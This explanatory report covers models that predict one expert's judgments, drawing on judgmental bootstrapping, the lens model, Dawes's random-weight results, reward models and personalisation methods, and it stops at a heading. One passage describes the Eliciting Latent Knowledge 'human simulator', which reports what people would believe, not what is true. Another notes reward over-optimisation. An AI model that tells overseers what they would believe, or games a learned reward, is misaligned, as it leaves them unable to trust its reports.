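# How well a learned model can stand in for one expert's judgments, and what is lost when the expert is absent

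## What a learned stand-in for one expert is

A learned stand-in for an expert is a model that uses a record of one person's past judgments to predict how that person, the target expert, would judge something new. Psychologists have fitted such models to individual judges since the 1960s, and recommender systems do something similar when they predict what rating a customer will give a film. Many recent stand-ins are language models. A stand-in's fidelity is how closely its judgments match the target expert's on items not used to build it.

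Suppose an expert has scored 200 proposals for a research funder over several years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 2,000 arrive, and she has time to review perhaps 50. The funder can send the rest to other people, or it can train a model on her 200 scores to predict what she would have given them.

Twenty research organisations use or are exploring measures to manage the number of funding applications, according to *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, Science Europe's summary of a workshop held in September 2026. AI-assisted screening is one of the more experimental measures. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six openly available language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils and compared their scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members.

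The demand for automating expert judgment extends beyond grants. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a great demand for automating judgments that people reach slowly, through analysis, outside reading and talking with collaborators, such as giving medical advice or judging a criminal trial. A model does not get tired, and it is still fast and cheap to run on the two-thousandth case.

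### What goes in and what comes out

The minimum input is a set of items and the expert's score for each, but some projects collect more. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, worked with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. They also gave each expert a questionnaire about their professional background, their criteria for each dimension, and the reasons for the scores on a few example proposals. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers logged what each annotator inspected on the screen and for how long, then played the session back and recorded the annotator explaining the decisions.

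Reasons are useful because a score alone shows what the expert decided but not why, though they are hard to collect. Asking for them during the task can disturb the judgment, so He and colleagues waited until afterwards. Experts who are asked later may give a neater account than the one they acted on, and Lin and colleagues warn that their experts' written criteria may partly be rationalisation after the fact.

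A learned stand-in gives its judgments in the same form as the judgments it was built on. One built on scores returns a score. The one in *PERSONAJUDGE* chooses the left reply, the right reply, or neither.

### Three targets that look alike

The funder could want a proposal's score of 4 to mean that this expert would give it a 4, that most experts would, or that the proposal deserves a 4. People easily mix up these meanings because an ordinary proposal gets the same score under all three.

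A learned stand-in for one expert predicts her judgments, which can differ from both her colleagues' judgments and the outcome. For example, she might give a 2 to a proposal for a battery material she has seen fail twice, while most reviewers would give it a 4. The funder then pays for the project, and the material works. A stand-in for her should still have predicted a 2, even though a 4 would have matched most reviewers and the outcome.

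A deviation item is one on which the target expert disagrees with the majority of other judges. Only these items can distinguish a stand-in for her from a model of the consensus. If she sides with the majority nine times in ten, a model that always predicts the majority's judgment will agree with her on 90% of cases, even though it contains no information about her. He et al. make the general point that matching the consensus does not guarantee a faithful simulation of any individual.

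Some learned judges are meant to capture a consensus among experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes automated judges of AI-written news answers. The team aims to extract standards from experts "without encoding any individual expert's personal views". They interview senior practitioners, write the shared part of their reasoning into editorial standards, and have other experts label examples under those standards. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. Where reasonable people differ deeply, a larger group decides, voting if it cannot agree. Each step removes individual views that a stand-in for one expert would have to keep. This is sensible for a public benchmark, which loses its authority if it reflects one reviewer's tastes, but it would defeat the purpose for a funder who wants a particular reviewer's opinion.

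*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known account of the gap between what a person would say and what is true. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond, people watch the vault through a camera, and a second model learns to answer questions about the diamond from those people's answers. The second model could become a "direct translator", which reports what is happening in the vault, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. It may be impossible to tell the two apart on the training data. Where the people made a mistake, training favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a failure, but a stand-in is supposed to simulate the expert, so if she would be fooled, a faithful model of her gives the same wrong answer. The harm comes when someone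 then treats that answer as a fact about the vault.

"What this expert would say" can mean the verdict she would actually give or the verdict her standards imply. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. She labels "Whatever you say, boss" inoffensive every time, and rejects that label every time she later reviews it. A model trained on her labels will copy the mistake. Whether the model should do so depends on which of the two the user wants, and labels alone do not distinguish them.

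### What a score is made of

A simple equation makes much of this easier to handle. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, use it for film ratings on the site MovieLens, and it carries over to proposals:

score = item quality + leniency + personal match + occasion noise

Item quality is the part of the score that all judges share. Leniency is how high or low the expert scores across items. Personal match is her own reaction to this item, beyond its general quality and her leniency. Occasion noise comes from mood, fatigue or circumstance and doesn't help predict her next judgment.

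Suppose reviewers would give a proposal 3.5 on average. The expert is strict and scores half a point lower than her colleagues. She especially likes field experiments, and this is a good one, which adds 0.8. She reads it at the end of a long day, which lowers her score by 0.3. Her score is 3.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 3.5. The table compares this proposal, A, with proposal B, which is of equal quality but uses a method she distrusts. The last two rows give the best possible predictions from a pooled model (a model trained on many people's judgments as if they came from one judge) and from a stand-in for her.

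| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Item quality | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leniency | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Personal match | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Occasion noise | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| **Her score** | **3.5** | **2.3** |
| Pooled model at its best | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stand-in at its best | 3.8 | 2.2 |

On proposal A, the pooled model is exactly right, but only because the three personal terms happen to cancel. The perfect stand-in is off by 0.3. On proposal B, where the terms don't cancel, the pooled model is off by 1.2 and the stand-in by 0.1. A single accurate prediction is therefore very weak evidence that a model has captured the expert's judgment.

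A pooled model can learn item quality well if it has enough judges, because their individual quirks average out. But this quality is only what the judges agree on. If the whole field overrates a fashionable topic, the 3.5 includes that error, and adding more judges from the same field will not remove it.

Estimating the expert's leniency requires her own labels, but not many. The builder can average the gap between her scores and other people's for the same proposals. If that gap typically varies by a point from one proposal to the next, an average over 25 proposals will typically be off by about 0.2 points.

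Personal match is the hard part to learn because it differs from item to item. No single correction captures it, so the model has to find a pattern in what the expert marks up and down. Other people's scores can help if the model keeps track of who gave which. Recommender systems work this way: they score each person and each film on a set of tastes inferred from everyone's ratings, or they look at how the same person rated similar films. A pooled model discards the names, so it can't use the scores this way. Even with the names, Chen and colleagues note, a recommender learns only the part of the match that has already shown up in the person's ratings. If none of the expert's 200 proposals involved animal experiments, her scores give at best indirect hints of what she thinks of them.

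Nothing can predict occasion noise, so even the best possible stand-in misses her score for proposal A by 0.3. Noise also makes the match harder to measure. After the builder subtracts quality and leniency from her score for proposal A, half a point remains. From one score, the builder can't tell whether that is a real preference of 0.5 or a preference of 0.8 on a bad day, but asking her again can show which. In another example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and another calls it inoffensive both times, which is a stable difference between people. With "Oh, that's just perfect", each annotator reverses their own label the second time. Some items are harder to judge consistently, so the size of the noise term may differ between proposals.

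The equation simplifies in other ways too. It assumes the parts simply add together, but a strict reviewer may be strict mainly with weak proposals. It also leaves out time, so it can't represent drift, a lasting change in the expert's standards.

The literature on noise in professional judgment has other names for these parts. In *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe two judges sentencing the same ten defendants. One is tougher on average (level noise), the two rank the cases differently (pattern noise), and each varies from day to day (occasion noise). *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to radiation oncology, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The larger difference is that a court wants less of all three, since a sentence should not depend on who hands it down, while someone building a stand-in wants to keep the leniency and the personal match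 and discard only the occasion noise.

### How a model takes in one person's judgments

One of the two basic ways to make a stand-in from a language model is to prompt it with examples, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The builder writes an instruction, adds some of the expert's past items with her scores, and ends with the new item unscored. The model then continues the pattern by giving that item a score. He et al. use between one and eight examples per prompt. The same model can stand in for a different expert as soon as the examples are replaced.

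Fine-tuning uses the expert's scored items as training data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs move closer to her scores. Lin and colleagues use a light version called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than a handful of examples can, and it produces a separate set of weights for each expert.

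A reward model is trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers usually build one to train the system to score higher. This risks over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while the outputs get worse by the human judgment it stands for. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, which is a language model with a small extra layer added so that it returns a single number for a text.

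The training data are mostly choices between two texts, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on either. The link between choices and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, the probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge picks A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice, which here is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of chosen items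 relative to rejected ones.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure. When one expert compares two proposals, her leniency affects both sides and cancels out, so a model trained only on her choices can learn which proposals she prefers but not how strict she is. A funder with a cut-off at 4 would also need some of her actual scores.

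The formula also has no term for who is choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among its assumptions, along with the assumption that one number per item is enough to explain every preference. If four experts compare A and B many times and A wins 75% of the time, a pooled reward model fits a score difference of about 1.1. The difference is the same whether each expert picks A 75% of the time or three always pick A and the fourth always picks B. In the second case, the model assigns the fourth expert a 75% chance of picking A, which that expert never does. Fitting the formula to each person's choices separately, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does to produce one reward model per user, removes that error but leaves each model with only one person's labels to learn from.

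## Linear models of a single judge, and when they beat the judge

Psychologists were fitting a separate model to each judge long before anyone trained a reward model, and their method was much simpler. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes one of the earliest examples, a 1917 study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. At the time, people used such ratings to predict the size of the crop. A simple formula based on features of the ears closely reproduced a typical expert's ratings, but it had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The formula showed that this was because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

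The corn formula therefore had high fidelity and low validity. Validity is the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most later research on models of judges measured validity, so its best-known result, that the model often beats the judge, is about predicting outcomes.

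### How to model a judge

The researcher starts with cues, which are numerical facts about each case, such as test scores. The judge sees the cues for a few dozen or a few hundred cases and rates each one. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the judge's ratings, without using the actual outcomes.

For example, suppose the funder's records rate every proposal from 1 to 5 on method, novelty and the applicant's track record. A regression on the expert's 200 scores might give

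score = 0.3 + 0.5 × method + 0.3 × novelty + 0.1 × track record

A proposal with a 4 for method, a 3 for novelty and a 5 for track record would get 0.3 + 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.7.

The expert almost certainly doesn't do this sum in her head. She may read the methods section first and lose interest if it is weak. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a model a "paramorphic" representation of the judge. Dawes (1979) explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the term means judges don't compute a weighted average, but a weighted average can simulate their judgments. The weights that describe her scores may therefore describe her reasoning poorly.

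Using the model in place of the judge is called judgmental bootstrapping, because the judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping, which resamples data.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) begins with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The centre rarely learns what happened to a caller, so it can't fit a formula to the outcomes. Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted to the psychologist's own judgments could improve on them.

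To find out, he needed a task where the outcomes were known. Paul Meehl had collected the results of a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), for 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 test scores and a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the scores to rate how psychotic each patient seemed, on an 11-step scale.

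The task seemed hard for linear models because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. Every clinician also had to spread the ratings over the scale in the same fixed proportions. This removed differences in leniency, which don't affect correlation anyway, so the study did not test whether a model can learn how strict a judge is.

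The average clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses. The average model of a clinician reached .31, and the best possible linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached .46. The gain from modelling was small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the clinician they came from (Dawes later gave the number as 26). No clinician beat their model by much.

These models were built on all 861 patients, so Goldberg also built models on some of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. Models built on 123 patients beat the clinicians in 79% of comparisons, and models built on 86 patients did so in 72%. At the hospital or clinic where the clinicians did best, even models built on 33 patients beat them in 62%.

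Goldberg argues that the model beats the clinician because it removes occasion noise, the day-to-day variation in the clinician's judgment. This variation is unrelated to the cues, so the regression can't reproduce it.

If this is right, modelling should help less when averaging several judges has already removed most of the noise. Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The average had a validity of .35, higher than that of the typical clinician or the typical model of one clinician. A model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. For a funder who only wants accurate predictions, asking several people may be better than modelling one, although every reviewer then has to read every proposal.

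### The lens model equation

A model of a judge loses some things that help prediction and some that hurt it. The lens model equation shows how the two balance. It comes from work in the tradition of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the cues as a lens between the judge and the world. The equation needs two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judge's scores and the other predicting the outcome:

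r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome.
- **R_e** is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues. The e stands for environment.
- **R_s** is how well the linear model of the judge reproduces the judge's scores. The s stands for subject.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the way the outcome does.
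- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge departs from the linear model in ways that track the outcome.

The linear model of the judge has a validity of G·R_e. The model is perfectly consistent, so R_s drops out, and it has no residual, so the C term disappears. The model beats the judge when G·R_e is greater than r_a.

For a judge with G = .9, R_e = .6 and R_s = .8, the model's validity is .9 × .6 = .54. The first part of the judge's validity is .54 × .8 = .432. The two square roots are .8 and .6, so the second part is .48 × C. The judge's validity is therefore .432 + .048 = .48 if C is .1, which is below the model's, and .432 + .144 = .576 if C is .3, which is above it. The two validities are equal when C is .225.

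C represents valid judgment that the linear model omits. A doctor may know that two mild symptoms are dangerous together, which a weighted sum can't express. The judge may also know something that isn't in the recorded cues. Goldberg's clinicians had very little of either kind of knowledge, with an average C of .08. Their average G was .68 and their average R_s was .77.

Researchers often call R_s "consistency", which is misleading. An expert who gives a 1 to every proposal with a method rating below 3, and ignores method otherwise, could repeat every judgment perfectly. Her R_s would still be below 1 because a linear model can't reproduce a cut-off. Measuring her self-consistency, which limits how well any model can predict her, requires asking her to judge the same proposals again.

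The equation has a more serious limitation for anyone building a stand-in. Suppose the expert always marks down ambitious proposals with small budgets, though these turn out no worse than others. The linear model misses this habit, which lowers R_s. Because the habit doesn't track the outcome, it adds nothing to C, so the equation treats it the same way as random error from tiredness. The model may even predict outcomes better without the habit, but it will mispredict her score for every ambitious proposal with a small budget and so lose part of her personal match.

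### Random weights do about as well

In 1971, Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg had, arguing that judges follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that the model extracts those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew the explanation, having begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all.

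To test this, Dawes had a research assistant generate linear models with random weights. The only knowledge in them was the direction of each cue, for example that higher test scores go with higher grades. The computer drew the size of each weight at random, and it did this 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting all the cues on a common scale. His 1979 article gives the validities for five sets of judgments:

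| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
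| Values the experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row. But models with random weights did better than the models of the judges in three rows and only slightly worse in Goldberg's data. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row. In the three student rows, equal weights also beat weights fitted to the outcomes by regression when Dawes tested the regression weights on new cases, because the samples were too small to estimate good weights.

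This happens because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking of cases, so almost any weights will do if they have the right signs. Suppose one reviewer's score is 2 × method + novelty and another's is method + 2 × novelty. If method and novelty are unrelated and equally variable, the two sets of scores have a correlation of .80. If method and novelty have a correlation of .5, as good qualities often do, the correlation between the scores rises to .93.

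A model that predicts better than the expert therefore hasn't necessarily captured the expert's judgment. If a formula with random weights can also beat the expert, the advantage may come from adding up the cues without noise, not from anything specific to that person. Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful for making decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data too easily.

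The same problem affects fidelity. The two reviewers above have opposite priorities, yet a model of one would look like a decent model of the other. The reviewers disagree on proposals that are strong on one cue and weak on the other. If a proposal is one point above average on method and one point below on novelty, the first reviewer rates it a point above average and the second a point below. If such proposals are rare, the overall correlation can be high despite this disagreement. A better test is whether the first reviewer's model predicts her ratings more accurately than the second reviewer's model does.

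The experts' knowledge still matters in Dawes's account, but mostly for choosing and reading the cues. In one study he describes, by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They rated several features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression. The doctors had identified useful features but combined them poorly, and any formula would still have needed someone to read the slides.

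Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models beat the judges they are based on. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Several ratios had a few extreme values, and after he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers. Since the winner depended on how the ratios were scaled, a difference of a few points shouldn't be given much weight. Dawes also pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

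### How big the advantage is, and for whom

Two meta-analyses have pooled the studies that report the terms of the lens model equation. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 task environments from 78 papers. On average, judges had a validity of .55 and their linear models had a validity of .64. These figures come from the working paper, and the published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers.

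Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges got feedback or a chance to learn, since people outside a laboratory rarely get either. That left 35 studies, with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. The models' average advantage was .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13), and they did better than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks. In an older tally by Armstrong, models were more accurate than judges in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two.

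The models' average advantage over human judges comes mostly from studies of students and other novices. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the advantage was .11 over novices, .05 over people with some training and .01 over experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann found .12 for novices and .03 for experts (confidence interval −.07 to .10).

Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages into the lens model equation gives a rough breakdown that helps explain this. Novices lose about .14 of validity because their scores depart from their own linear policy, and they regain only .01 through C. Experts lose about .09 and regain about .06. The average C was .17 for experts and .03 for novices, so experts know useful things that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out.

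An expert and her model can therefore be equally accurate and still give different judgments. Removing the noise in her judgments makes the model more accurate, losing her knowledge of special cases makes it less accurate, and the two effects happen to be about the same size. A funder who looked only at average accuracy would see no harm in replacing her, but the model would do worse on the unusual proposals, where her departures from the formula made her judgments more accurate.

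The evidence on experts is limited, though. Only 27 of Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 environments involved experts, and experts and novices mostly worked on different tasks. Only one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection compared experts and novices directly, and the models had no advantage in its four weather-forecasting tasks.

Kaufmann and Wittmann ran a second analysis that corrected for measurement error, using 44 of the tasks. The average advantage rose to .23, and the pattern reversed, with .22 for experts and .17 for novices. The correction can't fully explain the reversal, because the same analysis without it gave .13 for experts and .02 for novices. The answer also depends on which tasks are included and how the averages are combined. I put more weight on the direct comparisons of judge and model, which agree across both meta-analyses, but the question is not settled.

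The models' advantage also depends on the type of task. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, it was .10 when the researchers gave the judges the cue values and .05 when the judges had to work them out. It was .10 in laboratory studies and .06 in the field. Part of the laboratory figure may be an artefact, because many experimenters built tasks in which a linear formula captured all the predictable variation in the outcome, leaving C at zero. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, the advantage was .08 when the outcome was objective, such as a stock price, and .03 when it was another person's judgment, though the second figure comes from only four tasks.

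A grant reviewer reads a long document and decides for herself what is relevant in it. These conditions favour the reviewer over a linear model of her judgments, so a funder shouldn't expect the model to improve on her.

Consistency can also do harm. Armstrong cites a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a warning sign. It correlated .49 with their predictions but −.03 with actual assaults. A model of these psychiatrists would repeat the mistake for every patient. Armstrong makes a similar point about journal reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings, so a paper with a surprising result may be published only if its reviewers are inconsistent.

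### Dropping the straight line

In a linear model, an extra point on one criterion is always worth the same amount. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Such a function, called isotonic, allows for cut-offs and for criteria that matter more in some cases than in others.

A reviewer may care most about soundness when a paper is weak and most about contribution when it is strong. She prefers a paper with 2 for soundness and 1 for contribution to one with the scores swapped, but prefers 3 for soundness and 4 for contribution to 4 and 3. No linear model can reproduce both preferences, because the first requires a larger weight on soundness and the second a larger weight on contribution. Kitch and Shah prove that, in the worst case, such mismatches make a linear model's error as large as that of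 random guessing, up to a constant factor. The result also holds for several common extensions of linear models.

Their method fits an isotonic function to the scores, with a penalty for departing from a straight line. With an infinite penalty, the method is ordinary linear regression, and with no penalty, the function can take any isotonic shape. The algorithm tries a range of penalties on three quarters of the data and keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter. If the evaluators do use a weighted sum, little is lost by using this method instead of linear regression.

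The amount of data makes a large difference to how linear regression compares with the new method. In one simulation, the overall score depended only on the worse of two weighted criteria. Linear regression had about 1.2 times the new method's error in recovering this rule with 50 examples, and more than 13 times with 1,000.

Real ratings are noisier. The method cut prediction error by only 8% to 12% compared with linear regression on Tripadvisor hotel reviews, where guests rate six aspects of a stay and the stay overall. But most of that error was noise that no function of the six ratings could predict. The part that a better function could remove fell by 54% to 69%. This fits well with Dawes's results, since a linear model can predict scores almost as well as any other model and still misdescribe how people arrive at them.

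Kitch and Shah then applied the method to 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rate presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. The algorithm selected a penalty of zero, and the fully linear model predicted held-out reviews worse than every other version. Reviewers gave much more credit for a higher score on one criterion when the paper was already good on the others. An extra point raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4.

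This is a pooled model. When a reviewer's overall rating differs from the one the model gives for the same criteria scores, Kitch and Shah treat the difference as bias, although part of it may be the individual judgment that a stand-in is meant to preserve. They estimate that removing the bias would change nearly 16% of the conference's decisions.

The criteria scores also come from the reviewers, so a model that turns them into an overall rating replaces only the last step of the review. Someone still has to read the paper and decide, for example, that its soundness is a 3. In Goldberg's study, by contrast, the cues came from a test, so the model could replace the clinician entirely.

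Fitting such a flexible function to one person would also take a lot of scores. Three criteria with four levels each give 64 possible combinations, so an expert who has scored 200 papers has seen each combination about three times on average, and some probably never. The isotonic assumption helps estimate scores for the missing combinations, but a linear model of the same reviewer has only four parameters.

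## Fitting a model to one person from few labels

A stand-in that reads the proposals themselves has far more to learn than a linear model does, and developers usually train such models on many thousands of judgments. One expert can't supply that many. The methods below therefore take most of what the model needs from other people's judgments, or from a language model's earlier training, and use the expert's labels for the rest. They differ in how much they treat as shared and how much as personal:

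| Method | Shared across people | Personal to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Everything | Nothing |
| Separate model | Only the language model it starts from | Everything learned in training |
| Shrinkage | A reward model, and how people's use of the scale varies | Two numbers that describe how she uses the scale |
| Reward features | A set of features | One weight per feature |
| Prior over people | The features, and how people's weights vary | One weight per feature, starting from the average person's |

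### A pooled model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), is a well-known early example of a language model trained with a pooled reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

The researchers also tested how well such a model predicts the preferences of people whose labels it wasn't trained on. They split the labellers into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted which answer a labeller preferred 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out, compared with 50% for guessing. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted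 a labeller's preference about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

The drop for new labellers could be small even if people judge differently, because a model that treats everyone the same hasn't learned any individual's tastes. Two labellers disagreed on 27% of comparisons, partly because of lasting differences in taste and partly because of noise.

How much a personal model can add depends on that mix. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues explain this with a game in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). A player picks one of two answers and then meets a randomly chosen person who approves of the choice or doesn't. The player does best by picking the majority's favourite or, if they meet the person first, that person's favourite. For the four experts in the earlier example, knowing who is judging raises the success rate from 75% to 100% if one of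 them always dissents, but leaves it at 75% if each picks A three times in four.

### A separate model for each person

The most direct alternative is to train on the expert's labels alone. This keeps other people's taste from distorting the model, though a small sample still can. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) predicted how individual people would rate photographs and measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual ratings put the photographs in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. A model fitted to ten of a person's ratings reached .325, and one fitted to 100 reached .606. A model of the average rater, which used none of the person's ratings, reached .640.

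So a separate model trained on 100 of a person's own ratings predicted their judgments less accurately than a good model of other people did. The separate model represents each photograph as 390 numbers, and ten ratings can't determine the weights on them, because infinitely many sets of weights fit those ratings perfectly but give different predictions for the next photograph. The separate model nearly matched the best method for people who had given 1,000 ratings, but few experts will ever label that much for a stand-in.

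### Shrinking towards the average

A compromise between the two, called shrinkage, is to estimate a trait of the expert from their labels and then move the estimate towards the average person's value. Leniency is the easiest trait to estimate this way because it is a single number.

Suppose the funder has ten of the expert's scores, and they average 1.0 below the crowd's scores for the same proposals. The gap varies from one proposal to the next with a variance of 1.0, the residual variance. Leniency itself varies between reviewers with a variance of 0.25. The weight on the expert's own data is

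weight = variance between people / (variance between people + residual variance / number of ratings)

With ten ratings, the weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) = .71, so the estimated leniency is −.71 instead of −1.0. With 40 ratings, the weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025) = .91 and the estimate is −.91. The weight would be only .20 with a single rating and .98 with 200.

The estimate moves towards zero because a full point below average is rare among these reviewers, so part of the gap is probably due to chance in the ten proposals. Across many reviewers, the average squared error is 0.25 if the funder ignores leniency, 0.10 if it uses each raw average without adjustment, and 0.07 if it shrinks each average towards zero.

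That advantage holds on average, but not for every reviewer. If the expert is one point stricter than her colleagues, the shrunken estimate from ten ratings has an expected squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.10 for her raw average. Shrinkage improves estimates for typical reviewers but worsens them for unusual ones, and a funder may want a stand-in for this expert because she is unusual. Collecting more labels from her reduces the problem.

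Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the method to 1,394 people who had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A shared reward model first gives each reply a number, and two personal numbers then convert it into a score:

her score = slope × reward + offset + noise

The offset is close to what this report calls leniency. The slope describes how widely a person spreads their scores for a given difference in reward. Raj estimated both for each person and shrank them towards the population average. This reduced the typical error on new replies by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3 points. Fitting each person's line without shrinkage reduced the error by 7.02%, so most of the gain came from giving each person their own line.

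Shrinkage matters more when labels are scarce. Personal lines fitted without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line fitted to everybody, while shrunken personal lines beat it from five ratings onwards. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common line, so Raj recommends leaving out personal adjustments until a person has given five ratings.

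Nearly all of the improvement comes from the offset, since shrinking the offset alone cut the error by 7.46%. Neither the offset nor the slope improves predictions of which replies a person prefers, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive slope leaves the order of the replies unchanged. The model picked the preferred reply in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the adjustment. This method would help a funder predict whether the expert would give a proposal at least a 4, but not which of two proposals she would prefer.

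Raj also checked whether information about a person could replace their ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was reliably related to either number, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the offset.

### Shared features, personal weights

To capture the personal match, a model needs to know what the expert likes about an item. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues splits this problem in two:

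r_h(item) = φ(item) · w_h = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

Here φ is a list of d features of the item, the same for everybody, and w_h is person h's list of weights on them. The formula resembles the linear models of clinicians in the previous section, but a language model learns the features instead of someone recording them in advance. It computes them from the text, in whatever form best explains the raters' choices.

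Two people can judge proposals on the same features and still prefer different ones because they weight the features differently. Suppose proposal A scores 2 points higher than B on the first feature and 1 point lower on the second. An expert with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A an advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into an 82% chance of preferring A. Her colleague, with weights of 0.5 and 2, gives A an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1, which becomes a 27% chance of preferring A.

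Training requires choices from many raters, each labeled with the rater's ID. The algorithm learns the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new expert, it keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a few dozen unknowns.

The codes are essential. When Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to features from inside a pooled reward model trained without codes, the result did no better than the pooled model itself. A model that has learned only average preferences apparently doesn't keep the features on which people differ.

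#### Why more raters help more than more labels

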